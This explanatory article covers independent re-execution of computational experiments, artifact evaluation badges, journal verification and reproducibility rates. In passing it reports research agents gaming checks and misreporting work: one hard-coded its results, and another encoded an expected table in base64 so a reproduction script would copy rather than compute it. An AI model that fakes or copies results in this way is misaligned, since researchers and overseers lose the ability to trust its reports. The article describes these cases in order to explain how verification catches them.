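# Independent re-execution of computational experiments to confirm logged results

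## What does re-running an experiment mean, and what can a match show?

Independent re-execution is a way to check a computational result. Someone who had no part in producing the result runs the same code on the same data, using a machine that the producer cannot alter, and compares the new number with the one in the original log or paper. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces the practice to Jon Claerbout, who worked on seismic data at Stanford. From at least 1990, he required his doctoral students to set up their theses so that a colleague could recompute everything, including the final figures, with a single command. Researchers now call the bundle that makes this possible an artifact. It contains the code, data, scripts and a description of the software environment.

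In machine learning, the reported number is usually a trained model's score on a test. The report may come from a person or, increasingly, from a research agent, which is an AI system that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results.

### What a log is worth

A log is a file that a program writes about its own run, and whoever writes the program decides what goes into it. A script that trains a model for two hours and then prints 84.2 can end its log with the same line as a script that only prints 84.2. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited 96 code repositories that research agents had produced, each with the agent's own report, and found one with hard-coded results of this kind. They had first excluded another 92 repositories for missing reports, code, data or model files, and the rate in those could be quite different.

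Carelessness is probably the more common problem. The log still looks fine if an agent edits the code after the run, if it reports results from a file left over from an earlier attempt, or if the logged run used different settings from the released script.

Some evaluators nevertheless accept the agent's own files as proof of work. *ReasFlow* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for applied mathematics, uses a grading rubric that gives a report 1 or 2 out of 10 for soundness if it has neither result files nor any trace of execution, and 9 or 10 if it has verifiable logs and outputs. This penalizes a report submitted without evidence, but it is much less effective against an agent that fabricates the result files too, because the agent controls the whole folder.

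A second run by someone else replaces the producer's own report with a number from a process the producer does not control. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, similarly advises checking high-consequence actions against independent measurements that the agent does not control. The re-runner still needs the log to know which command, settings and seed (the number that fixes a random generator's sequence of draws) to use. Often that information is missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 autonomous research systems came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a particular run.

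In a hypothetical case, a research agent logs 200 training runs of two GPU-hours each, for a total of 400 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. The agent reports that its new method scores 84.0, 84.2 and 84.6 on three seeds, against a mean of 83.2 for the existing method, or baseline. The three scores average 84.27, so the claimed gain is 1.07 points. At this stage, the agent's owner has only files that the agent wrote.

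### The ACM's three terms and the exchange of 2020

The vocabulary for all this is a mess, and some of the mess is recent. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society that publishes journals and conference proceedings in computer science, marks papers with badges when their artifacts or results have passed a check. The current definitions in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* come to this:

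- Repeatability: researchers can reliably repeat their own computation.
- Reproducibility: an independent group can get the same result using the author's own artifacts.
- Replicability: an independent group can get the same result using artifacts that it developed entirely by itself.

Independent re-execution tests whether a result is reproducible. Suppose an agent logs a score of 84.2. If the agent runs its own code again and gets 84.2, the result is repeatable. If an outside engineer runs the agent's code on a new machine and gets 84.2, she has reproduced the result. If a team writes its own code from the agent's description of the method and gets 84.2, it has replicated the result.

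Until 2020 the ACM used "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round. It had adopted its definitions in 2016 with reference to the international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement. Barba objects that this vocabulary has no entry for replicability, and that its "reproducibility" could just as well cover a new operator who runs the same analysis on another computer. Meanwhile, much of computational science had followed Claerbout, who called a result "reproducible" if others could rebuild it from the author's programs and data. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that the ACM's publications board voted to swap the two definitions after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization (NISO). NISO approved its own recommended practice, *Reproducibility Badging and Definitions*, in January 2021.

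The ACM's swap of "replicated" and "reproduced" can still confuse readers. The ACM counts badges issued up to May 14, 2020 as version 1.0 and later ones as version 1.1, and it did not alter documents that already carried a badge. A 2018 paper marked "Results Replicated" therefore passed the test that the ACM now calls reproduction. The archived policy, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), also mixes the two schemes. Its "Reproducibility" entry combines the old label, "different experimental setup", with the new definition, which involves using the author's own artifacts.

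Other fields have never agreed on how to use "reproduce" and "replicate". Barba sorts the literature into writers who use the words interchangeably, writers who use "reproduce" to mean same data and same methods, and writers who use "replicate" to mean that. Political science tends to use them interchangeably. Gary King's 1995 article on the subject uses "replication" 96 times and the verb "reproduce" twice, and social-science journals still call an artifact a "replication package".

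The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes yet another distinction between the two terms. It defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, which is close to the ACM's current definition, but its definition of replicability requires newly collected data. A team that rewrites a method from scratch and tests it on the same public benchmark as the original study can therefore replicate the result by the ACM's definition, but by the National Academies' definitions it has neither reproduced the result (the code is new) nor replicated it (the data are old).

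A rewrite shares fewer mistakes with the original than a re-execution does, and the ACM's archived policy treats getting the same result with author-supplied artifacts as only a weak form of confirmation. But a rewrite is not always the better test, because a disagreement is hard to interpret. Barba cites an argument by the statistician David Donoho and colleagues that when two separate implementations give different numbers, the only way to find out why is to have both in runnable form and compare them in detail. Re-execution keeps the code fixed, which rules out one major explanation for a mismatch.

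### How far back a re-run starts

Researchers get from raw data to a reported number by training a model, saving it, running it on the test, scoring its answers, and averaging the scores. A re-run can start at any of these steps, and the re-runner has to trust the results of the earlier ones.

Some scripts reproduce a table without re-running the experiment. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) describes Artisan, an agent that reads a software-engineering paper and its artifact and writes a script to regenerate a table of results. During development, one script consisted of a single command that printed a summary file already included in the artifact. In another attempt, the agent had access to the expected table and encoded it in base64 (a way of writing data as plain letters and digits) to hide the numbers in the code, then decoded it when the script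 ran. Both methods copy the results instead of computing them, so they guarantee a perfect match and would "confirm" a false table as readily as a true one. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a project on making machine-learning artifacts easier to re-run, rules out this shortcut in its benchmark by never counting a score file that came with the artifact as a measurement.

The shallowest check that computes anything is re-scoring saved outputs. The re-runner takes the model's stored answers from one run, compares them with the correct answers and calculates the score again. In the invented case, this would expose a typing error in the 84.2, a faulty metric (provided the re-runner uses her own scoring program), or a score that the agent made up. It would not expose made-up answers, because an agent that can write a file of predictions can also adjust the file until it scores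 84.2.

Last-mile reproduction covers more of the chain, because it starts from the saved raw outputs of all the runs and repeats the whole analysis: scoring, exclusions, averages, the comparison with the baseline, and the final table. The false reports it can catch are mostly bookkeeping errors. For example, the baseline's 83.2 may be an average over the wrong runs, or a fourth seed that scored 82.9 may have been left out of the table. A re-runner can find the omitted seed only if the agent kept that seed's outputs, so they would want the saved files from all 200 runs, not just the reported ones.

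Replay from a checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training, tests the model itself. The re-runner can load the final checkpoint and have the model answer the test questions again, which exposes predictions that the model never produced. She can also resume training from an earlier checkpoint and see whether the agent's code produces the later one. If it does not, the later checkpoint may have come from somewhere else. Neither test shows where the checkpoint she started from came from. If the invented agent had downloaded a stronger public model and saved it under its own file name, the model would score 84.2 on every evaluation. Wang and colleagues therefore accept an official checkpoint as input for the 398 of their 1,029 benchmark tasks that only require evaluating a model, but they do not accept evaluation alone as proof that anyone completed a training task.

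Full reproduction starts from the raw inputs and repeats every step. Done in a clean environment (a newly built machine or container, with no files left over from the original run), it can expose all the false reports above, as well as results that depended on something outside the released code, such as a cached dataset or an unrecorded edit. Baek and Pradel give a short example in which the script runs a program on example data and then parses its output. A last-mile script would do only the parsing. For the invented agent, full reproduction of the three reported scores takes three training runs, or six GPU-hours. This would not check the other 197 runs or establish how the agent came to report these three.

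### Reading a mismatch and a match

Wang and colleagues have a simple model of a measured score that helps with both outcomes. They write it as

Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the score to expect on average from a faithful run of the experiment as the paper specifies it, D is the shift that comes from departures from that specification, and ε is random variation around zero. The logged score and the re-run score each have their own D and ε. Subtract one from the other, and μ drops out:

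Y(log) − Y(re-run) = [D(log) − D(re-run)] + [ε(log) − ε(re-run)]

A mismatch means that the right-hand side is not zero, but it does not show which of the four terms is responsible. The original may have departed from the specification, or the re-runner may have, or the difference may be chance, because training the same model twice rarely gives exactly the same score. Averaging several re-runs shrinks the random part on the re-runner's side but does not remove a persistent shift. If the logged number never came from a run, the model does not apply, but the mismatch looks the same from outside. Baek and Pradel found 20 previously unknown errors by following up disagreements between papers and re-runs. Some errors were in the papers and some in the artifacts, and it took further inspection to tell which.

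Shen and colleagues describe a re-run that returned an image-quality score of 30.66 where a research agent had reported 32.24. Treating this as a mismatch would have been unfair to the original, because the model checkpoint file was actually a web page saved under the checkpoint's name. The full pipeline could not run, and only the evaluation stage produced a number. They classed the result as blocked, a category they keep separate from mismatches. Wang and colleagues also separate the two. Of 1,463 measurements from 36 machine-learning papers, 183 ran and gave an incompatible number, while 186 could not run properly because of missing files, software conflicts or defects in the code. Combining the two groups would roughly double the number of reported failures, but only about half of them would be evidence against the original number.

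A match can also be ambiguous. If the logged run and the re-run depart from the specification in the same way, the two D terms in the equation are equal and cancel. Suppose the invented agent's code lets some test questions slip into the training data. This raises both scores by the same amount, so the re-run also gives 84.2. The National Academies note in a footnote that if the source code contains a mistake and a second researcher uses the same code, the results will be consistent but incorrect. A match on all three seeds would therefore show that this code, with these data and settings, yields 84.0, 84.2 and 84.6. It would rule out a fabricated score, provided that the re-run computed the scores and did not copy them. It would not establish that the new method is better than the baseline, because that also depends on factors such as how much effort the agent put into tuning each one.

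A re-run can match the reported numbers even when the code contradicts the report. Of the 96 agent-made repositories that Shen and colleagues audited, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, and in 8 of those 33 the code contradicted the report in some way. Another report in the set credited a lower error on a causal-inference benchmark (0.1539, down from 0.1829) to one technique, while the evaluation code implemented a different one. Re-running such code can reproduce the result without testing the technique named in the report. Reading the code works better here. The part of their auditing system that inspects a repository without executing it flagged 7 of the 8. It also raised many false alarms, and its results matched the human auditors' on 78% of repositories overall, so a person still needs to check the code before treating a flag as a finding.

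## How do conferences and journals check results by re-running them?

At computer science conferences, volunteers on an artifact evaluation committee, usually graduate students or early-career researchers, re-run a paper's code. This committee is separate from the one that selects papers and normally starts work only after selection is over. Journals that check results tend to employ people to do it, and they can withhold publication until the check is complete.

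### An artifact's path through a committee

If a conference accepts a paper about the invented research agent's new method, the agent's owner has little time to submit the artifacts. SOSP, a conference on operating systems, planned to notify authors on July 3, 2026, close artifact registration on July 6 and collect the artifacts on July 13, according to SOSP's *Artifact Evaluation*.

The owner submits the paper, the artifact and an appendix to the evaluators. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025), who chaired committees at the systems conference EuroSys, describe the appendix used there in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*. The appendix lists the required hardware and software, the paper's main claims, and the steps for running each main experiment and comparing the outcome with the published one. *Badges*, sysartifacts' checklists for systems conferences,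 adds the exact command behind each claim and a rough estimate of the time and disk space it needs. In the invented case, the main claim is a gain of 1.07 points over the baseline, so the owner would supply commands for the new method's three training runs and for the runs behind the baseline's 83.2.

Evaluators then bid for artifacts that suit their expertise and hardware. EuroSys aims for three or four evaluators per artifact and gives each evaluator one to three artifacts. Evaluators know who the authors are but remain anonymous to them. Authors have to keep visitor tracking off the artifact's web page because it could reveal who downloaded the files.

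The first phase, called "kick the tires", lasts one or two weeks. The evaluator installs the software, looks for missing files and runs a small example. The *Call for Artifacts Submissions* for ICSE, a software engineering conference, warns that an artifact is unlikely to pass if it takes more than 30 minutes to install and configure, because the evaluators won't have time for it. When something breaks, the evaluator writes to the authors anonymously through the submission website, and the authors can send a fix. cTuning's guidelines for MICRO 2023, a computer architecture conference, say the aim is to help problematic artifacts pass rather than fail them. SPLASH, the umbrella event for the programming-language conference OOPSLA, tells authors that almost all artifacts earn at least one badge.

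When evaluators help fix an artifact, the badge describes the repaired version, which may differ from the code that produced the paper's numbers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, propose that evaluators grade their own interventions. Under their proposal, installing a missing library or correcting a file path is harmless. If the evaluator has to change the algorithm, the metric or the core data processing, the artifact can no longer earn a badge for working code, because the evaluator wrote part of the code that now works.

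For the main re-run, evaluators use their own machines, their university's, or a cloud service. Some artifacts need such unusual hardware that evaluators have to log in to the authors' machines remotely. This isn't strictly independent re-execution, because the authors control the environment. D'Elia and colleagues accept that such a re-run can't be trusted as much as one in which the evaluator downloads the code and runs it in isolation.

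The evaluator's three runs might give 83.9, 84.3 and 84.4, an average of 84.2 against 84.27 in the paper. D'Elia and colleagues think that requiring identical numbers is unworkable, since even room temperature can change a processor's clock speed and therefore the measured performance. The rules for the security conference NDSS 2025, published by secartifacts, require the main results to be reproduced within a tolerance that still supports the paper's main claims. (The privacy symposium PETS gives a figure of 5%.) Here the new method still beats the published baseline by a full point, so the evaluator would probably be satisfied, provided that the baseline's runs also come out near 83.2. She should also check the scripts. Under the sysartifacts checklists, producing the right output isn't enough, and the scripts need enough documentation for a reader to see that they correspond to the claims,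 which gives some protection against a script that prints a copied result.

The evaluators discuss their reviews and agree on a decision, which SOSP scheduled for August 25. The authors deposit the final artifact in a permanent archive such as Zenodo, which gives it a lasting identifier. They also print the badges on the paper's first page.

Six or twelve GPU-hours of training fit easily into this schedule, but larger experiments may not. EuroSys allowed 60 days between artifact submission and decision in its main 2021 round, but only 20 days in the fall round of 2025, including seven for the initial "kick-the-tires" phase. The MICRO 2023 guidelines warned that re-running some experiments, such as deep-learning training, can take weeks or even months, so some artifacts may be unable to earn the Reproduced badge. NDSS lets authors propose a scaled-down experiment if they can explain convincingly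 why it is still significant. SIGCOMM's *Call for Artifacts* (2026), for a networking conference, accepts a detailed screen recording when results take more than 24 hours to produce. Watching the authors' recording is not a re-run, and SIGCOMM doesn't offer the Reproduced badge.

### What each badge certifies

Most of these conferences use the ACM's badges or close copies of them. Only the last two badges in the table require anyone to obtain the paper's results again.

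| Badge | What it certifies | Results obtained again? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | Relevant material sits in a permanent public archive | No |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The artifact has documentation and all its key parts, and the software runs | Not necessarily |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The artifact is Functional, and its documentation and structure make it easy to build on | Not necessarily |
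| Results Reproduced | Another team got the main results using the authors' artifact | Yes |
| Results Replicated | Another team got the main results without the authors' artifact | Yes |

An artifact can earn the Available badge even if it partly contradicts the paper's results, according to ETAPS, a group of European software conferences. The Functional badge is the most likely to mislead, because "the code works" sounds like "the results hold". The invented agent's code could well earn Functional if it trains for a few steps and scores a sample of the test questions without crashing, whether a full run would end at 84.2 or at 70.

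Evaluators disagree about what the Functional badge requires. When two of Wu's colleagues independently reviewed 24 artifacts with a draft of their scoring guide, they chose the same final badge for only 54.2% of them. One source of disagreement was whether Functional requires the full results or just a representative run. The pair reached full agreement after the team clarified the rules, but they were re-reviewing the same 24 artifacts, so this is weak evidence of how often two reviewers from outside the team would agree on new ones.

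SIGOPS's *Lessons from Five Years of Artifact Evaluation at EuroSys* reports that the committees of 2021 to 2025 awarded 161 Available badges, 136 Functional and 75 Reproduced. Authors choose which badges to apply for, so the difference between 136 and 75 does not mean that 61 re-runs failed.

The ACM treats its three badge categories (availability, evaluation and validated results) as independent, so a paper can hold a Reproduced badge for an artifact that the public never sees. Readers then know that someone reproduced the results, but they can't try it themselves. In *The goals of artifact evaluation*, a post on neuromancer.sk, a researcher who has served on artifact evaluation committees since 2021 objects that this arrangement produces only a stamp on the paper, which readers can rely on only as much as they trust the evaluators.

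The ACM's wording for the Reproduced badge requires another team to obtain the results "in a subsequent study", and ETAPS cautions that this may be more than a time-limited committee can do. ICSE takes the wording literally. In 2026, only older papers can apply for its Reproduced and Replicated badges, and their authors have to point to a separate publication that obtained the results again.

### From SIGMOD 2008 to the calls of 2026

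The database conference SIGMOD began checking the repeatability of experiments in 2008. The first formal artifact evaluation, with a dedicated committee and a badge, was at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2011. Stoica's *Artifact Evaluation* dates the practice's arrival in programming languages to OOPSLA 2013, in security to WiSec 2017 and in systems to SOSP 2019. *Artifact Evaluation for Distributed Systems* (2024) counts 8 artifacts submitted across all of computer science in 2015 and 614 in 2021. The 2015 figure looks too low, since committees had been running for four years by then, but nobody disputes the growth. EuroSys needed 98 artifact evaluation committee members in 2025.

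By 2026 the conferences' rules had diverged. USENIX Security has the strictest rule on sharing, making acceptance conditional on the artifact being publicly available. Authors who can't share must justify this when they submit the paper, and reviewers who don't accept the justification can have the paper rejected. The Functional and Reproduced badges are still optional. USENIX evaluates artifacts for these badges after the deadline for final papers, so evaluators in the first cycle of 2026 had about six weeks and no printing deadline to meet.

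Some other venues have cut back on re-running experiments. For OSDI '26, a systems conference, USENIX offers only the Available badge, although it still expects authors to include instructions for replicating all the results. CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware, dropped its Reproduced badge in 2025. Other venues encourage re-running. MLSys' *Call for Artifact Evaluations* and USENIX's *FAST '26 Call for Artifacts* both urge authors to try for the Reproduced badge. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which first ran artifact evaluation in 2026, also offers it.

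The ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems (CAIS), held in San Jose in May 2026, is the venue closest to the invented agent's paper. CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation* permits three combinations of badges. Most software should aim for Available, Functional and Reproduced together. Datasets, and artifacts that depend on a custom environment the authors can't open to others, can seek Available and Functional. Code that the authors can't publish can seek Functional and Reproduced. Evaluation is optional and takes place after a paper is accepted. Authors had to submit artifacts by April 24 and received decisions on May 11, so the evaluators had 17 days for one or two artifacts each.

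A large share of machine-learning papers never goes through a committee of this kind. Keita and Homan (2026) point out in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has authors confirm on a checklist that they disclosed their training details, error bars and computing resources. An author who made up the results can still tick every box. In a separate reproducibility challenge, volunteers choose accepted papers to replicate.

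### Journals and outside certifiers

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes eight journals, has required authors to supply packages of their data and code since 2004. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022) reports that this made packages more available but not necessarily reproducible. In 2018 the association appointed Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University as its first Data Editor, and since 2019 his team has checked packages before the journals finally accept papers.

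Once a journal has conditionally accepted a paper, the authors send in a replication package. It contains all the code that processes and analyzes the data, any data that isn't already in a trusted repository, and a README file that explains where the data came from and how to run everything. The package goes to a lab at Cornell, where undergraduates do most of the checking under the supervision of the Data Editor, an assistant editor and a graduate student. About 50 students work there over a year. The assigned student follows the instructions, runs the code, compares the output with the manuscript, and judges whether the README is clear and the data's origin is properly documented. The student then writes a report that goes back to the authors.

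The students' training exercises illustrate what goes wrong. One is a fake article with a single table, whose code needs an add-on package that the README doesn't mention. Another is a real article that lacks the code for cleaning the data and for drawing some of the figures, which Vilhuber and colleagues call a surprisingly frequent problem. The third uses confidential Scandinavian register data, and the student writes the whole report without running any code. Authors regularly give the Data Editor private access to confidential data, but where that is impossible, the lab can check only the documentation, so "verified by the AEA" can mean quite different things for different papers.

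By early 2022 the lab had verified more than 1,000 articles in roughly two years. Conferences would struggle to copy this because they lack permanent staff and because their experiments can need far more computing power. Most economics packages use Stata or Matlab, two commercial statistics and computing programs, and run on an ordinary desktop machine, so one student can check dozens of them. A single model-training artifact may need a rack of GPUs.

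The *American Journal of Political Science* uses a third party to check the results of accepted papers. Under a policy the journal adopted in 2015, authors deposit their package in its online archive. Staff at the Odum Institute, a social-science research center at the University of North Carolina, then re-run the analysis and compare the output with the paper's tables and figures. If they find discrepancies, the authors have to correct the package or the paper, and the journal publishes the article only after the check succeeds.

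Outside certifiers check results independently of the journal. The French agency cascad re-runs an author's code and issues a certificate that rates how closely the output agrees with the manuscript. It can also work inside a secure data center, so it can check results based on confidential data, which most other checkers can't. CODECHECK is a looser, volunteer scheme. A "codechecker" runs the author's workflow and publishes a certificate with the outputs attached, so that readers can compare them with the paper themselves. The codechecker isn't expected to debug the code or judge the science. According to Vilhuber and colleagues, Odum and cascad rely mainly on graduate students and professionals. None of these bodies has a stake in the result, but readers have to rely more on the checker's judgment with a cascad rating than with a CODECHECK certificate.

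### What a container fixes and what it leaves open

Evaluators spend much of their time getting software installed. The usual remedy is a container, typically made with Docker. The author writes a text file of build instructions, called a Dockerfile. Docker uses it to build an image, a stored copy of the whole software environment, and anyone with the image can start identical containers from it.

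*Preparing Reproducible Scientific Artifacts using Docker* (Canesche, Leißa and Pereira, 2023) works through an example that compares four ways of searching for a faster version of a machine-learning model. The example's Dockerfile starts from a particular release of the Ubuntu operating system. It sets the date, time and language, installs the libraries, fetches and processes data from public repositories, and fixes the folder in which everything runs. Finally, it names the entry point, the program that starts when the container does. An evaluator no longer has to guess which library versions the experiment used, why a script is looking for a folder that exists only on an author's computer, or which script to run first.

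Code Ocean, a commercial platform, offers much the same thing as a hosted service. Its "capsule" combines code, data, environment and a run script, and a reader can run it from a web browser without installing anything. The reader depends on the company to keep the service going.

A container image does not include the hardware. This matters a lot in Canesche and colleagues' own example, because their results are running times measured on a particular AMD processor with 32 GB of memory. On another machine, the container will start normally but the times will differ. The researchers also had to write separate Dockerfiles for two processor families and for Nvidia GPUs. The image can include the numerical libraries for a GPU, but the driver is part of the host machine. Two evaluators who use the same image on different GPU models may therefore get slightly different training runs.

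A container also doesn't preserve remote services that the code calls. If the invented agent's scoring script sends each answer to a commercial language model for grading, the image contains the code that sends the request but not the model. The provider can update the model, which can change the score, or retire it, which leaves the script unable to produce a score.

Downloads cause a similar problem, depending on whether the authors saved a Docker image or only a Dockerfile. An image contains the files Docker downloaded during the build. A Dockerfile contains only their addresses, so a rebuild three years later may fetch a newer library or fail because a dataset has moved. However, an image saved from the authors' working machine can also contain leftovers, such as an old checkpoint or a table of finished results, and it's hard for outsiders to tell how any of its contents got there. The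 sysartifacts checklists therefore require a script that creates the container from scratch. Authors would do well to deposit both the image and the Dockerfile.

How long artifact links keep working depends on where authors host the files. A check reported in a neuromancer.sk post found that 1 of 380 artifact links from USENIX Security 2025 was broken, compared with 16 of 53 from ACSAC 2024. ACSAC, another security conference, seemed to accept almost any link, including links to personal web pages and to a site meant only for anonymous peer review.

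### Is artifact evaluation worth the effort?

Many people who have prepared or evaluated artifacts doubt that the work is worth the effort. *HotOS XIX Panel Report* (De Viti, Pirelli and Anand, 2023) summarizes an open discussion at a workshop on operating systems, where most attendees wondered whether conferences should drop the reproducibility badge. Authors could spend months preparing an artifact, and evaluators also spent a lot of time on it. Both groups were mostly students, and attendees thought that neither learned much. Some evaluators were in their first or second year of graduate school and lacked the experience to test reproducibility thoroughly. Attendees also worried that the badges would discourage students from research that can't earn all three badges, such as building new hardware. One example was Enzian, a research computer from ETH Zurich, which took a lot of extra work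 to make remotely accessible to evaluators.

The attendees agreed that a committee should concentrate on making artifacts available and usable, and leave reproduction to later research. The neuromancer.sk post, written from the evaluator's side, similarly argues that evaluators have very little chance of spotting a bug that invalidates the findings in the time available, and even less of catching faked findings. Its author had seen artifacts pass every check in their appendix even though the code was very hard to read. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) provide some support for this view in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results Reproduced Badges*. They managed to reuse fewer than half of 97 artifacts that already held the badge.

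The weakest part of the panel's case was its claim that computer science has too little evidence of fraud to justify policing every paper. If hardly anyone re-runs the experiments, we would expect little known fraud whether or not fraud was common. Keita and Homan cite a count by Shepperd and Yousefi in which computer science accounts for 2,816 of the 33,955 entries in the Retraction Watch database, and 56% of the computer science retractions came with little or no explanation. Those unexplained retractions don't establish fraud, since nobody can tell what caused them. But they make the panel's confidence in 2023 harder to share, and language models have since made a plausible table of results very easy to produce.

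Olszewski and colleagues, cited by Keita and Homan, examined nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four security conferences over a decade. They found no statistically significant improvement in whether artifacts were available or worked after the conferences introduced evaluation committees. In that period, though, evaluation was largely voluntary and came after acceptance, so authors with poor artifacts could choose not to take part. The result counts against voluntary evaluation but doesn't show what compulsory evaluation would do.

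The EuroSys chairs draw roughly that conclusion. They would make evaluation mandatory for all accepted papers, with exemptions for industry and other special cases, and eventually let the outcome influence acceptance. In the meantime, they want paper reviewers to tell the evaluators which claims matter most, because the two committees currently hardly communicate. In *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026) argue for a similar change for a different reason. They argue that language models have made good prose easy to produce, so polished writing is now poor evidence of careful research, yet reviewers still spend much of their time criticizing the writing. Treude and colleagues want reviewers to spend that time on the artifact instead. They admit that the plan fails if artifact review is just added to reviewers'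 existing work, and that language models can also make a weak artifact look tidy and well documented.

Economists point to benefits that the HotOS discussion left out. Vilhuber and colleagues say that a pre-publication check would have caught an error that led to a 2021 retraction in the *Journal of Finance*. The error instead came to light two years after publication. They still consider it an open question, including within the AEA, whether checking before publication is the most efficient use of the effort.

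The panel's organizers, De Viti, Pirelli and Anand, suggest their own compromise in *Artifact evaluation, theory and practice*. They would award a single badge for reusability, based on precise checklists, because the existing badges are too easy to earn. Attendees had reported an "available" artifact that was empty. Reproduction would move to "reliability tracks", where researchers publish short papers that confirm or contradict earlier claims. Each paper would have to include a new implementation and a re-run of the original artifact, if one exists, and the original authors would have a right of reply when a paper contradicts them. This would give the people who do the work more time and a publication. However, most results would remain unchecked, because a result would be checked only if someone wanted to write about it.

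Keita and Homan object that the Functional and Reusable badges show only that code can produce results, not that it produced the ones in the paper. They want conferences to require a signed record of the original run, made as it happens by software that the author doesn't control. The record would cover the code, settings, program output, reported scores and hardware activity, and an outside service would hold the signing key. Keita and Homan have built a tool for this and are promoting it, so they have an interest in the proposal's adoption.

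The complaint has less force against the Reproduced badge, because if an outside team runs the code and gets 84.2, it matters much less whether the author's own run ever took place. A signed record would be most useful for the experiments in the MICRO warning, which take too long for anyone to repeat, although it would certify a run of faulty code as readily as a run of correct code. The invented agent's owner could also learn from the record how many runs there were, which re-running three seeds can't show. The service logs every run made under the recording software, including failed and interrupted ones, but any runs the agent made outside that software would be missing.

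## How often do published results survive a re-run?

If the authors have posted their data and code, a re-run usually reproduces the published numbers. Most failed attempts end before anything is run, because the data or code isn't available.

Xu and Yang (2026) measured how often published political science results survive a re-run in *Scaling Reproducibility*. They listed all 3,464 quantitative papers that three leading journals published from 2010 to 2025, then sampled eight per journal per year. This gave 384 papers with 3,382 statistical models. An automated workflow tried to fetch each paper's replication package, run all the code and compare the output with the paper's tables. Claude, a language model, directed the workflow and interpreted error messages, while ordinary statistical programs did the calculations.

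Xu and Yang estimate that 29.6% of papers were fully reproducible before the journals adopted transparency rules in 2015 and 2016, and 79.8% afterwards. Among papers with an accessible package, the figure was 94.4%.

### From 384 papers to 237 matches

A "reproducibility rate" can mean the share of papers with a package, the share whose code runs, or the share whose numbers match. These can be very far apart. Of Xu and Yang's 384 papers, 275 had a package in a public repository. Another 24 dropped out because their data were restricted or proprietary, which left 251 with usable data and code that could run. Of those, 237 matched fully. As a chain of rates:

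275/384 × 251/275 × 237/251 = 0.716 × 0.913 × 0.944 = 0.617

The same re-runs give a success rate of 94.4% if papers without usable materials are excluded and 61.7% if they are counted. Xu and Yang's sample includes eight papers from a year with 27 and eight from a year with 177, so they weight each journal and year by the number of papers it published. This gives their estimate of 67.2% for all years.

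Unlike this funnel, *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) separately counts code that runs but gives the wrong answer. It covers 100 replication packages from the ICSE conference. Forty ran completely and another 24 ran in part, but only 14 reproduced their papers' results, all of them among the 40 that ran completely. Of the other 26 complete runs, 12 gave different outputs, 2 gave no results, and 12 couldn't be judged because the instructions were missing or the output was too unclear to compare with the paper.

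### What Xu and Yang counted as a match

Xu and Yang compared regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one quantity is associated with another. Their workflow rounds each coefficient from the code to the number of decimals in the paper and requires an exact match. A paper is "fully reproducible" only if every coefficient in its main-text regression tables matches.

The 94.4% figure is strict in one respect. Xu and Yang describe a 2017 paper on vote buying in Colombia in which 31 of 35 coefficients matched. The other four depended on a survey file that the author wasn't free to share. Every number the workflow could check was right, but the paper still gets only the second grade, "largely reproducible", and would count as a failure in that figure.

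The workflow is lenient in other respects. It ignores figures, descriptive tables and simulation results. It also ignores standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each coefficient, because papers report them inconsistently and some depend on a random seed. If a paper reports a coefficient of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, and the re-run gives 0.50 with 0.30, the workflow would record a match even though only the first result is statistically significant by the usual standard.

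The workflow can also produce false matches. It pairs each published coefficient with the most suitable output, and a package may print hundreds of numbers, so a short coefficient such as 0.02 could match the wrong regression. Xu and Yang try to prevent this by linking tables to the commands that produced them. But the human review they describe for this task covers failures, so a false match is less likely to be caught than a false mismatch.

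Some of the 237 packages also needed repairs before they would run. Xu and Yang list ten packages that needed larger repairs, nine of which then matched fully. Without those nine, the rate would be 228 of 251, or 90.8%. The workflow routinely rewrites file paths and other small details, so even that isn't the rate for untouched packages.

### Did the journals' rules cause the rise?

Xu and Yang repeatedly describe the journals' requirements as the cause of the rise. They write in the abstract that the requirements "drive reproducibility", and in the body that policy change "drove the improvement". In a few places they write only that the requirements "are associated with" higher rates, which is closer to what the design supports. They compare the same three journals before and after a rule change, but include no journals that kept their old rules. The difference would therefore also include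 the effects of anything else that changed around 2015, such as attitudes to data sharing.

Older packages have also had more time to disappear. In a second exercise, Xu and Yang revisited 67 papers whose packages an earlier project had collected, and 12 of those packages were no longer publicly available. So some papers now counted as "no package" may have had one when they were published.

Still, the rules probably had some effect, since a journal that requires authors to deposit files before publication will receive more files. Most of the improvement was in the availability of files. Where Xu and Yang could get the data, only a small share of models failed to match in any period. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, found a similar pattern in 12 economics and political science journals. The share of papers with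 a package rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–2023. Where a journal appointed a data editor in that period, much of the improvement came within a year.

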